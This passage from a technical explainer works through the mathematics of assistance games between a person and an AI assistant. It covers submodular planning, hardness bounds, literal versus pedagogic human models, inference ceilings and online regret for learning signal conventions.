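Ananthakrishnan and colleagues begin by taking the human policy out of the search. Once the assistant's policy is fixed, the person's best policy is easy to find: for each preference, send whichever signal leads to the highest reward. So the planner only has to search for an assistant policy, which is a list of signal-response pairs such as "left, tea" and "right, coffee". For a preference θ and a set S of such pairs, the value-of-assistance function is the best reward available among them:

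V_θ(S) = the largest r(a, b; θ) over all pairs (a, b) in S

Here a is the signal, b is the response, and r is the reward, including any penalty for sending the signal. If S is empty, the value is 0. The planner looks for the set with the highest average value over all preferences. In the example above, this leaves 30^10, or about 6 × 10^14, assistant policies, which is still a lot to check one at a time.

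The search is manageable because the function has diminishing returns. Suppose the person wants tea of strength 0.5, and the planner is considering the pair "right, brew at 0.5", which earns 1. If the planner hasn't chosen any other pair yet, adding this one raises the value from 0 to 1. If the planner has already chosen "left, brew at 0.1", which earns 0.84, adding it raises the value by only 0.16. A new pair adds only the amount by which it beats the best pair already chosen, and adding pairs to a set never makes its best pair worse. A set function with diminishing returns is called submodular. The average over many preferences is also submodular, because the property holds for each preference separately.

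More specifically, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that every assistance game, even one with graded rewards, is a weighted collection of yes-or-no coverage questions, like whether any of the chosen trolleys has the book. Suppose that for some preference three pairs earn 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The reward can be split into three parts, each depending on one such question: 0.2 if the set contains any of the three pairs, another 0.4 if it contains one of the best two, and a final 0.4 if it contains the best. A set whose best pair is the middle one earns 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is that pair's reward.

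The planner groups the pairs by signal and takes at most one from each group, because the assistant needs to know what to do after each signal. For example, a policy can't contain both "left, tea" and "left, coffee". The sets of pairs that follow this rule form a partition matroid. A matroid is a collection of allowed sets with two properties. Removing an item from an allowed set leaves an allowed set, and if one allowed set is smaller than another, some item from the larger set can be added to the smaller one to make another allowed set. The first property holds here because dropping a pair never breaks the rule. The second holds because if one policy covers fewer signals than another, the larger policy covers some signal that the smaller one doesn't, so the planner can add that signal's pair to the smaller policy.

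Because of the matroid structure, a planner that builds a policy one pair at a time can always extend it until every signal has a response, although the pairs already chosen may rule out the best policy.

### Why efficient search stops at 63%

In the maximum coverage problem, someone is given a collection of sets and a number k, and has to choose k of the sets that contain as many different elements as possible. It is the library problem in another form. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any maximum coverage problem into an assistance game as follows:

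1. Each element becomes a preference, and all preferences are equally likely.
2. Each set becomes a response.
3. The person gets k signals, which cost nothing.
4. The reward is 1 if the set chosen by the assistant contains the person's element, and 0 otherwise.

Any choice of k sets gives a joint policy whose success rate is the share of elements those sets contain. Conversely, a deterministic assistant policy uses at most k sets and can't succeed for any element outside them. Randomizing doesn't help, because the assistant can always respond optimally without it. So an efficient method for finding good joint policies in every assistance game would also be an efficient method for maximum coverage.

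A theorem Uriel Feige proved in 1998 implies that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fraction of the best possible reward above 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge range of problems for which nobody has found one. Feige showed that it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of collections of sets. In the first kind, some k sets together contain every element. In the second, no k sets together contain more than a share of 1 − 1/e of the elements, plus a margin that can be as small as one likes. Suppose a planner had an efficient method that always reached at least 70% of the best possible reward. On the first kind of collection, it would find k sets containing at least 70% of the elements. On the second, with a margin of one percentage point, it could never find k sets containing more than about 64%. The planner could therefore tell the two kinds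 apart from the result. The same argument works for any fraction above 1 − 1/e.

The conditions in this proof are about as favorable as an assistance game allows. The distribution of preferences is known, signals are reliable and carry no penalty, all rewards are 0 or 1, and one planner sets both policies. The only difficulty is choosing which responses get a signal, so players who have to learn a good division over time face it too. Feige's theorem also means that it can be hard to tell whether M signals are enough for full reward.

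But the result is about the worst case across all games, and many games are easy. In an identification game, the planner only needs to sort the preferences by frequency and keep the top M. With few signals, the planner can try every combination. If signals are free, choosing 4 trolleys out of 50 gives 230,300 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly, but choosing 40 out of 500 gives more than 10^59, which is far too many to check.

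Some games are easy because of how their preferences are arranged. In the branch library, every trolley holds an unbroken run of books. The planner can start with book 1 and pick the trolley that contains it and reaches furthest, which is A. The next missing book is 4. Trolleys B and C both have it, but B reaches book 6 and C only book 5, so the planner picks B and is done. This method always finds the smallest number of trolleys when each one carries an unbroken run, but it has no obvious counterpart when the trolleys hold arbitrary selections.

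### What greedy choice guarantees

A natural shortcut for the general case is to choose responses greedily, adding at each step the one that increases the average reward the most. In the branch library with two buttons and six equally popular books, a greedy planner first picks trolley C, because it has four books while A and B have three each. Either remaining trolley then adds only one new book, so the greedy policy serves five of the six preferences. The best policy, which uses A and B, serves all six.

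This is also a trap of the earlier kind. Suppose the person presses left for books 2 to 5 and right for books 1 and 6, and the assistant answers left with trolley C and right with trolley A. The person can't get book 6 from either button. The assistant can't provide more than four of the requested books with the left button or more than one with the right. To serve everyone, the person would have to split books 2 to 5 between the buttons, and the assistant would have to stop using trolley C at the same time.

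When signals are interchangeable, meaning that they all cost the same and only the response affects the reward, greedy choice always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible reward. To see why, suppose the best policy uses M responses and the greedy planner is still short of its total. Adding all M of those responses at once would close the gap. Because returns diminish, their separate contributions add up to at least their joint contribution, so at least one of them alone would close 1/M of the gap or more. The greedy planner picks the most useful response available, so it closes at least that much at each step. After M steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/M)^M of the best total. This is 1/4 for two signals and about 0.35 for ten, and it never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37.

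With two interchangeable signals, greedy choice is guaranteed to get at least 75%, and it got 83% in the branch library. The guarantee falls towards 63% as the number of signals grows. A smarter efficient method could do better in some games, but no efficient method can guarantee more than 63% in all games unless P = NP.

Extra signals can make up for a poor search. Suppose a library has many overlapping trolleys, and some four of them together hold all 1,000 books, but the planner doesn't know which four. With four signals, greedy choice serves at least 684 books. With more signals, each new trolley supplies at least a quarter of the books still missing. After 25 trolleys, fewer than one book can be missing, so the reader gets every book with far fewer than 1,000 signals, though many more than four.

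The guarantee is weaker when signals are not interchangeable. Suppose the person signals by holding out a mug or a glass, and the assistant pours tea or juice. The person wants juice 51% of the time and tea 49% of the time. Tea earns nothing in the glass because the heat would crack it. Juice earns 1 in the mug but 0.98 in the glass, which is slightly too small. The greedy planner first assigns juice to the mug, the pair that earns the most on average (0.51). That leaves only the glass for tea, so the policy stays at 0.51. The best policy is to pour tea into the mug and juice into the glass, which earns about 0.99. The greedy policy earns barely more than half of that because it used the more versatile signal for a preference that the other signal could have served.

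The greedy policy earns at least half the best policy's reward. When the greedy planner chooses a response to a signal, it could also choose the best policy's response to that signal, so its choice adds at least as much reward as that response would. By diminishing returns, its choice also adds at least as much as the best policy's response would add to the finished greedy policy. Summed over all signals, the greedy reward is therefore at least as large as the total that the best policy's responses could add to it, so the best policy's reward is at most twice the greedy reward. The same guarantee holds for partition matroids in general, and the example of the mug and the glass comes close to this bound.

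A planner can get back to 1 − 1/e by first assigning fractions to the responses for each signal, such as 60% tea and 40% juice for the mug, instead of choosing one response. It scores each coverage question by adding up the fractions on the signal-response pairs that would satisfy it, up to a maximum of 1. Finding the fractions with the highest total score is a standard optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. The planner then draws one response for each signal, using the fractions as probabilities. If the fractions for a question add up to 1 over M signals, the chance that at least one draw satisfies it is at least 1 − (1 − 1/M)^M, which is more than 63%. With the mug and the glass, the highest-scoring fractions are all 0 or 1, so they give the best policy directly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues build their learning algorithms on a similar relaxation, but draw the responses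 in a more elaborate way.

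## How a person's behaviour can waste signals

The number of available signals sets only an upper limit on what an assistant can learn from a person. The buttons in the drinks example served only to send a message, but in many tasks the assistant has to learn from actions that also do part of the work. A person who thinks only about the work may use one action for several preferences and never use another.

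Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) give an example from cooking in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In each turn, a person and a robot can each prepare one unit of meat, bread or tomatoes, or wait. The person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes) and can't tell the robot which. The person therefore has four signals for two preferences, more than are needed to identify the preference exactly.

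A literal human chooses any action that suits the task, as if acting alone. If they want soup, they pick one of the three ingredients at random. If they want a sandwich, they pick meat or bread at random. Tomatoes reveal that they want soup, but meat and bread fit both dishes, and a literal human never waits. The formula for unreliable signals measures how much this wastes by adding up the highest probability of each action under either preference: 1/2 for meat, 1/2 for bread, 1/3 for tomatoes and 0 for waiting. The four signals count as only 1.33, so if the two dishes are equally likely, the robot can identify the right one after one turn in only two thirds of games.

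A pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what the robot can learn from them. In the best solution to this game, the person prepares tomatoes if they want soup and waits if they want a sandwich. Waiting doesn't help make the sandwich, but the robot can infer from it which dish to make.

### A ceiling on what the assistant can infer

Suppose a person and an assistant are building one of two shapes from blocks. Each has one block left, which can go either at the side or on top. The "wide" shape needs both blocks at the side, while the "corner" shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1 point. The person places their block first, and the assistant sees where it goes.

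A literal person acts as if the assistant already knew the shape. If they want the wide shape, they place their block at the side. If they want the corner shape, either placement is fine because the assistant can supply the other, so they choose each half the time. Now suppose they want the wide shape, but the assistant starts out giving it a probability of only 0.25. They place their block at the side, and by Bayes' rule the assistant's belief in the wide shape becomes

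(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The assistant still thinks the corner shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person had no better move, because starting on top would have misplaced a block and convinced the assistant that the person wanted the corner shape.

Researchers call this limit an inference ceiling. If an action is optimal for both the true goal and another goal, and the person always chooses evenly among optimal actions, the assistant's belief in the true goal after seeing that action is at most

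m·b / (m·b + k·b′)

Here b and b′ are the assistant's prior beliefs in the true goal and the other goal, and k and m are the respective numbers of optimal actions. The person takes the observed action with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the other, and Bayes' rule then gives the formula. Any further goals that fit the action lower the assistant's belief in the true goal.

In the block game k = 1, m = 2 and b′ = 1 − b, so the ceiling is 2b/(1 + b), which exceeds one half only if b is greater than one third. Below that, the assistant always builds the wrong shape for a person who wants the wide one, however rational the person is. With b = 0.25, the assistant's belief that the person wants the wide shape rises to 0.375 if the person misplaces their block 10% of the time, and to 0.4 if they never misplace it.

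### Getting past the ceiling

People who want the corner shape could help at no cost by always starting on top. An assistant that expected them to do this would know that a block at the side meant the wide shape. Both players can arrive at this convention through one round of reasoning about each other:

1. Assume that the person is literal, and calculate what the assistant would believe after each action.
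2. Assume that the assistant usually chooses the response that looks best given those beliefs, but sometimes chooses another.
3. For each goal, find the action that earns the person the most with this assistant.
4. Check that no action is best for two goals, and that these actions lose no reward compared with what a fully informed pair would earn.

Suppose the prior on the wide shape is 0.25 and the assistant makes mistakes moderately often. After a block at the side, it also places its block at the side about 40% of the time. After a block on top, it wrongly adds another on top about 12% of the time. A person who wants the corner shape therefore earns 1.20 on average by starting at the side and 1.76 by starting on top. A person who wants the wide shape earns 0.80 by starting at the side and −0.24 by starting on top. The best first move now depends on the goal, so an assistant that follows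 this reasoning can identify the goal from the first block.

The mistakes in step 2 are necessary. Without them, the assistant would always choose its best literal response, answering "side" with "top" and "top" with "side". A person who wanted the corner shape would earn 2 either way, so they would have no reason to prefer one placement.

Games that pass both checks in step 4 are called action-separable. In these games, the policies from this one round form the best possible joint policy, because they earn as much as a pair that already knew the goal. Finding them doesn't require searching through all the joint policies, and takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

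However, each goal needs its own action, so a game can be action-separable only if it has at least as many signals as goals. The procedure recovers signals that a literal person wastes, but it can't make up for having too few. It also doesn't help with the unlabelled drinks buttons, even when there are enough of them. A literal person has no reason to prefer one button to another, so the assistant learns nothing from step 1 and the buttons are still tied in step 3.

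Labels might break the tie between conventions that work equally well. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, describe a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours seems natural, but the opposite convention works just as well if both players follow it. People tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, but if none does, they have to learn one from experience.

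The procedure also assumes that the person notices small differences in reward. The parameter β measures how consistently they choose better actions: an advantage of d in expected reward makes an action e^(βd) times as likely. With β = 5, the assistant's belief in the wide shape rises from a prior of 0.25 to about 0.86 after a block at the side, more than twice the ceiling. But if the prior is 0.01, the assistant in step 2 makes almost the same number of mistakes after either placement, and a person who wants the corner shape gains only about 0.017 in expected reward by starting on top. With this prior, the assistant's belief in the wide shape passes one half only when β reaches about 270. These figures are calculated for idealised people, and real people may not notice such a small advantage.

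### When informing the assistant costs something

The most informative action isn't always the most useful one. In the paperclips and staples game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. A literal person makes one of each only if θ, the value of a paperclip, is exactly 0.5, because otherwise two of the preferred item are worth more. The signal of making one of each therefore goes almost entirely unused.

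Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and the mixed batch is worth 1, so the person loses 0.02 by making the mixed batch. But a robot that sees two staples makes 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas one that sees the mixed batch makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

This is worthwhile when it gives a higher total over both moves. If the person makes two staples and the robot makes 90, they earn 92 × (1 − θ). If both make mixed batches, they earn 51. These totals are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the person should make the mixed batch whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

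Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach a robot that expects expert behaviour. But if every θ is equally likely, a literal pair earns 69 on average, and teaching adds only about 0.27. Teaching helps mainly in the narrow range where the person is almost indifferent between the two items. That range would be even narrower if the person's own output were worth much more relative to the robot's.

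### Early simulations of teaching

The 2016 paper also compared literal and pedagogic demonstrations in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each game. The robot then started from a random position and moved on its own. The reward at each position depended on 3 or 10 features with unknown weights. The robot estimated those weights with a standard inverse reinforcement learning method.

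The literal demonstrator went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The pedagogic demonstrator balanced collecting reward against taking a path typical of the true preferences, and in one illustrated case it visited both high-reward areas. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of weights, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and performed better when it learned from the pedagogic demonstrations.

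The robot learned best from pedagogic demonstrations when it assumed the person would make some mistakes. It learned nothing when it assumed the person would act randomly. If it assumed perfect behaviour, many different preferences would lead to the same path, much as two goals share an optimal action in the block game.

Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often a human-robot pair would succeed in a cooking game with four recipes. They compared a literal pair with one in which the person teaches and the robot expects to be taught. The robot initially considers every recipe equally likely. A higher β again means the person chooses more consistently.

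| Person's consistency | Literal pair | Pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always chooses the best action | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps when the person acts almost at random. Once the person is fairly consistent, teaching helps more than further consistency does. A pedagogic pair with β = 5 does much better than a literal pair in which the person never makes a mistake.

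In 2018, Malik and colleagues made larger games of this kind solvable. The older method considered every possible rule for choosing the person's actions based on their preferences. The new method fixes the robot's plan and directly calculates the person's best action for each preference. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a game with six in about 0.3 seconds. In games with three ingredients, the literal solution failed to make the right dish up to half the time, and the pedagogic solution never failed.

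They also simulated people and robots with mismatched expectations, using four recipes. When the person was pedagogic, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time, averaged over the behaviours the robot had been trained to expect, but success fell to about 75% when the robot expected a literal person who makes mistakes. When the person was literal, average success was about 70% if they chose perfectly and about 40% if they didn't. The person's behaviour therefore mattered more overall than the robot's expectations. A literal person doesn't provide some of the information, and the robot can't recover it by interpreting their actions differently.

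### Do people teach?

These simulations assume that the person knows how to teach, so the results don't show how real people behave. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, first published in 2016, in which people changed their behaviour when asked to show a task rather than do it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning learned more from the demonstrations meant to teach, even though it doesn't model the person as teaching.

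People can have difficulty giving a robot effective demonstrations, as Sena and Howard (2019) found in experiments with 30 and 36 participants, reported in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*. Feedback based on a model of how the robot learned improved participants' teaching efficiency by about 169–180% compared with unguided teaching.

Malik and colleagues tested a pedagogic and a literal robot with 12 people in a virtual cooking task with two to five recipes. The person and robot had two turns, and the robot moved first. The pedagogic robot did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no clear difference with fewer. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. However, the researchers had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught, which may have encouraged them to teach it. Many participants said they had behaved similarly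 with both robots. The researchers call the study very preliminary.

### The safer mistake

An assistant that expects teaching can draw the wrong conclusion from a person who isn't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it were allowed, a pedagogic person would walk on the grass to show the robot, but a literal person might choose the pavement anyway. A robot that expects teaching would therefore become too confident that walking on the grass isn't allowed.

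Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never less harmful on average than the opposite one, in which a literal assistant works with a pedagogic person. Write U for the reward the two players share, H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic human, and R₀ and R₁ for assistants that expect each of them. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal human does. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The result covers every game in which the players share a reward, but any of the inequalities can be an equality, and the result doesn't specify how large the gaps are.

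They then tested both assistants on data from 60 people in one of the experiments by Ho and colleagues. The participants moved around grids of coloured tiles and earned 10 points for reaching the goal. There were three colours, and each was either safe or deducted 2 points, so the assistant had eight possible reward functions to choose between. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their demonstration.

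The literal assistant did better with the teaching group than the pedagogic assistant did with the literal group, as the theorem predicts. But the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pedagogic assistant with the teaching group, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that some people in the teaching group weren't really teaching, since the pedagogic model fitted only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%. That was still higher than the literal assistant's accuracy, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

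A more accurate model of human behaviour might not fix this. Milli and Dragan give an example in which one model assigns four times as much probability to the observed actions as another, but less to the person's true preferences. A model can become more accurate overall by predicting unambiguous actions well, but the assistant needs accuracy most when actions are ambiguous.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, provide some support for pedagogic assistants. They prove that if both players reason about each other until their policies stop changing, small differences in what they assume about each other cause only small changes in those policies. Stopping after one or two steps, as many practical models do, makes the policies much more sensitive to these differences. But the difference between a literal person and a teacher may not be small,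 so the result may not apply to an assistant that mistakes one for the other.

The block game shows what is at stake in choosing the safer assistant. With a prior of 0.25 on the wide shape, the average rewards are:

| | Literal assistant | Pedagogic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.5 | 2 |

The literal assistant is safer if nobody teaches. But it never completes the wide shape, even for a person trying to teach, so a quarter of requests always fail. The pedagogic assistant earns more on average if over a third of people teach, a threshold that the 70% in Milli and Dragan's data exceeds. But this calculation assumes that everyone fits one of the two models exactly, and their experiment suggests that people don't. The literal assistant seems the better default when little is known about its users, unless its prior is too strong for them to correct.

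An assistant can sometimes avoid this choice by changing the situation so that even literal behaviour is informative. In the block game, it could go first and put its block at the side, which is correct for both shapes. The person would then finish whichever shape they wanted, without having to teach. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) develops this idea for robots, which choose actions so that the person's next action best distinguishes between the possible goals. The method assumes that the goal stays the same throughout the interaction and that designers have specified how people would pursue each goal.

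## Learning when the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance

An assistant that starts without a model of how people behave has to learn from experience what the signals mean. In the online game, the person is learning at the same time, and the preference may change every round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair's approximate regret per round can still shrink to zero if the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance. They first solve the problem for an imagined planner who sets both policies and then divide the solution between the two players.

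### A planner who sets both policies

In each round, the planner chooses a joint policy, then learns the preference and collects the reward. Afterwards it can work out what every other joint policy would have earned.

The planner assigns fractions to the M_A possible responses for each signal rather than committing to one policy. As in the search for the best fixed policy, it scores these fractions with capped sums. In the drinks example, when the person wants tea, the score is the sum of tea's fractions on the two buttons, capped at 1. If every drink starts with a fraction of 1/3 on each button, the score is 2/3.

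This score is concave, so a blend of two sets of fractions scores at least as high as the same blend of their separate scores. Because a concave function has no inferior peaks, the planner can improve its fractions in small steps without getting stuck in a poor convention, whereas two players who take turns improving their policies can get stuck in one.

After each round, the planner slightly increases every fraction that would have raised the score, then rescales each button's fractions so that they still add up to 1. A request for tea therefore increases tea's fraction on both buttons. Once tea's fractions add up to 1 across the two buttons, increasing them further wouldn't raise the score, so more requests for tea change nothing, while requests for coffee can still increase coffee's fractions and reduce water's. If the person rarely wants water, the fractions may settle near half tea and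 half coffee on each button.

For one signal, the regret of this procedure against the best fixed fractions is at most √(T log M_A / 2), where log is the natural logarithm. Because the score is concave, the total regret is at most the sum of these bounds over the M signals, M√(T log M_A / 2). With a million rounds, 4 signals and 16 responses, this bound is about 4,700, or less than 0.005 per round.

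The planner then draws a policy, picking one response for each signal with its fractions as the probabilities. With half tea and half coffee on both buttons, a request for tea scores 1, but both buttons bring coffee 25% of the time, so the request succeeds only 75% of the time.

Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues (2023), in *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization*, developed this combination of fractions, small steps and random draws for a wide class of problems with diminishing returns. Their regret bound rests on two facts:

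1. The score of an actual policy is exactly its reward, so the best fixed fractions score at least as much in total as the best fixed joint policy earns.
2. On average, a policy drawn from the fractions earns at least 1 − 1/e of their score.

The planner's expected total is therefore at least 1 − 1/e times the difference between the benchmark's total and the regret of the planner's fractions. The planner's approximate regret is at most a constant times M√(T log M_A), and in the example it is at most about 3,000.

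In the procedure printed in the appendix by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the planner writes the fractions as a weighted list of whole policies and draws one of them. If the list consisted of "tea on both buttons" and "coffee on both buttons", a request for tea would succeed only half the time, which is below the 63% that the proof needs. Drawing independently for each button avoids this problem, and so does swap rounding, which the proof relies on.

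### Dividing the solution between two players

The person can do the planner's calculation alone, because it uses only the reward function and the past preferences. In each round, they work out the planner's current joint policy and follow the human half. The assistant doesn't know its own half, so it has to learn from the rewards how to respond.

Let B be the benchmark's total, P the total that the planner would have earned, and Q the total that the pair earns. Adding and subtracting P gives

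α × B − Q = (α × B − P) + (P − Q)

The first bracket is the planner's approximate regret. The second is the reward the pair loses because the assistant doesn't yet follow the planner's policy for it.

A quantity called tracking regret puts a limit on the second bracket. Ordinary regret compares a learner with one fixed policy. Tracking regret compares it with the best sequence of policies that divides the game into p stretches and uses one policy in each. The planner's assistant policies form such a sequence, with a new stretch each time the planner changes its mind, so P − Q can't exceed the assistant's tracking regret. Therefore

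approximate regret ≤ planner's approximate regret + assistant's tracking regret

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues add a small term for the chance that the planner changes more often than expected.

This arrangement solves the kettle problem, where both players kept correcting the same misunderstanding at the same time. The person now ignores the assistant's mistakes. If the planner's policy is to press left for a hot drink, the person keeps pressing left even after the assistant fills a glass from the tap, so only the assistant has to change.

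The assistant runs a separate learner, such as Fixed-Share (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998), for each signal. Fixed-Share moves weight towards responses that have earned high rewards, then spreads a little of the total weight across all responses. A response that has done badly for a long time can therefore recover quickly when the signal's meaning changes. The tracking regret over p stretches is of order M√(M_A T p log(M_A T)).

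The most important term in this bound is √(Tp). If the stretches are equally long, each lasts T/p rounds, and learning the right responses within one adds about √(T/p) to the bound. Over p stretches, the total is p × √(T/p) = √(Tp). If the planner changed its policy every round, p would equal T and the bound would be linear in T. The person should therefore change rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly.

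### How rarely the person should change

The planner described so far changes its policy far too often because its fractions shift slightly after every round. Even if the fractions stayed the same, a new random draw each round could give a different policy.

To keep the fractions from moving, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use an algorithm from *Improved Differentially Private and Lazy Online Convex Optimization* (2023). Agarwal, Kale and colleagues designed it partly for privacy, since each new decision can leak information about the data behind it. The algorithm maintains a probability distribution over possible sets of fractions and uses one set drawn from it. After each round, it updates the distribution and either keeps the current set or draws another. The higher the current set's new probability density is relative to its old one, the more likely the algorithm is to keep it. One round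 out of a million hardly changes the distribution, so the algorithm usually keeps the current set.

The planner generates its random numbers once, at the start, and reuses them in every round so that the same fractions always produce the same policy. This leaves the expected reward unchanged, but the effects of an unlucky draw last longer. If the fractions are half tea and half coffee for both buttons, an unlucky draw could make the planner bring coffee for both until the fractions change, whereas fresh draws would even out within a few rounds.

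With about √T changes, the planner's regret is still of order √T. The assistant's tracking regret is then about √(T × √T) = T^(3/4), which is the larger of the two. Including the numbers of signals and responses, the pair's approximate regret is of order

M^(5/4) × M_A^(3/4) × T^(3/4) × log(M_A T) + M_A × M × √T

The average regret per round therefore shrinks to zero, but slowly. If the bound's constant factor is 1, then with 4 signals and 16 responses the bound exceeds T until T reaches about four trillion rounds. The pair may well learn much faster in practice, since the bound covers the worst sequence of preferences in the worst game.

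A different number of changes seems to give a better rate. Agarwal and colleagues let the user choose any budget of S changes, with a regret of about √T + T/S. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the numbers of signals and responses, the two costs are:

| Changes of policy | Planner's regret | Assistant's tracking regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 31,600 | 33,600 |
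| 100 | 11,000 | 10,000 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 101,000 | 3,200 | 104,200 |

The total regret is lowest when its two parts are roughly equal, which happens at about T^(1/3) changes, and it is then about T^(2/3). Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't state this rate, but it appears to follow from their decomposition and the theorem by Agarwal and colleagues.

### Telling the assistant about a change

The assistant wouldn't have to relearn its policy through trial and error if the person could tell it the new one. The person has only M signals, but can spell out a long message by sending several in a row. Before the game starts, the players need to share a code that translates sequences of signals into assistant policies, and a random string of signals that means "a new policy follows".

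When the planner changes its policy, the person stops signalling their current preference and sends the string, followed by an encoding of the new policy. When the string appears in the most recent signals, the assistant decodes the next signals and follows the resulting policy until the next announcement.

With a million rounds, 4 signals and 16 responses, the message has these lengths:

- The string has 2 × log₄(1,000,000) signals, rounded up to 20.
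- The policy has to specify one of 16 responses for each of the 4 signals. Two signals can distinguish 4 × 4 = 16 responses, so the whole policy takes 4 × 2 = 8 signals.

An announcement therefore takes 28 rounds. The rewards in those rounds may be poor, because the signals are unrelated to what the person wants at the time, but the pair can lose at most 28 per change. The loss from relearning a policy from rewards grows with the length of the stretch, but the length of an announcement grows only with the logarithm of T. The total loss from about √T changes is therefore about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

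The string has to be long enough that it is unlikely to appear by chance. The chance that 20 given signals match a random string is 4^(−20), or about one in a trillion. There are fewer than a million places in the game where a match could begin, so the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the game is less than one in a million. Even if a false alarm ruined the entire game, the risk of one would add less than 1 to the expected regret.

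This calculation assumes that the players draw the string after the sequence of preferences is fixed. Otherwise, someone who knew the string could arrange the preferences so that the person's ordinary signals spelled it out. The assistant would then read the next eight ordinary signals as a policy and follow it until the next real announcement. A string drawn afterwards is independent of the person's ordinary signals, because those depend only on the preferences and the planner's own random numbers. (A reactive adversary could learn the string from the first announcement and then imitate it.)

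The resulting approximate regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the numbers of signals and responses. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the same two rates, T^(3/4) and √T, without the logarithms.

A better rate doesn't guarantee much over a short game. For a million rounds with 4 signals and 16 responses, the proof limits the number of changes to about 110,000, again taking the hidden constant as 1. Announcing each change takes 28 rounds, so the announcements could take 3.1 million rounds, more than three times the length of the game. Over ten billion rounds, the same formula limits the announcements to about 8% of the game.

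### Why exact regret can't grow more slowly than √T

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no pair of algorithms can keep exact regret, measured against the full benchmark, below order √T in every game. Their example has two preferences but only one signal, so the signal carries no information. Suppose the person wants tea or coffee in each of a million rounds, and the whole sequence is drawn at random before play. The probability of tea is either 0.5005 in every round or 0.4995 in every round, and the assistant doesn't know which.

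Always bringing the more common drink earns 1,000 more on average than always bringing the other, and 500 more than guessing. But the assistant can't quickly find out which drink is more common. The expected number of requests for tea is 500,500 if tea is more common and 499,500 if it is less common, and the actual number typically differs from the expected number by about 500. Even after seeing all million requests, someone who picked the likelier case would be wrong about 16% of the time. The assistant's regret must therefore be of order √T, which is 1,000 here, in at least one of the two cases.

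Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that their √T rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors. However, this argument doesn't apply to their upper bound, which is for approximate regret. In the same game, the benchmark earns about 0.5 a round, so the reduced target is about 0.32. An assistant that guesses earns 0.5, so its approximate regret is strongly negative.

A planner with unlimited computing power wouldn't face a √T barrier in approximate regret at all. It could keep a weight for each of the K possible assistant policies, pair each with the person's best response, and choose among them in proportion to their weights. A standard guarantee for this method, known as multiplicative weights, is that for any ε up to 1/2 the planner can earn at least

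(1 − ε) × (benchmark's total) − (log K) / ε

Setting ε to 1/e gives an approximate regret of at most e × log K. With 4 signals and 16 responses, K is 16^4 = 65,536, so the approximate regret is at most about 30 however long the game lasts. The √T lower bound therefore can't hold for approximate regret without some limit on computation or on what the players can tell each other.

### The reward that approximate regret leaves out

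Approximate regret can vanish even if the pair misses up to about 37% of the best reward in every round. For example, if the benchmark gets a reward of 1 per round for a million rounds, a pair that gets 0.632 per round has almost no approximate regret, but its total reward is 368,000 lower.

The reduced target can be too low to detect a bad convention. The pair that was stuck serving only tea and water had a success rate of 70% when 80% was possible. The reduced target is 63% of 80%, or about 51%, so the stuck pair exceeds it and its approximate regret becomes more negative every round.

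Efficient learners can't guarantee a higher fraction in every game unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient randomised method never returns yes when the answer is no, and returns yes with at least some constant positive probability when the answer is yes. Most researchers believe that RP doesn't contain every problem in NP.

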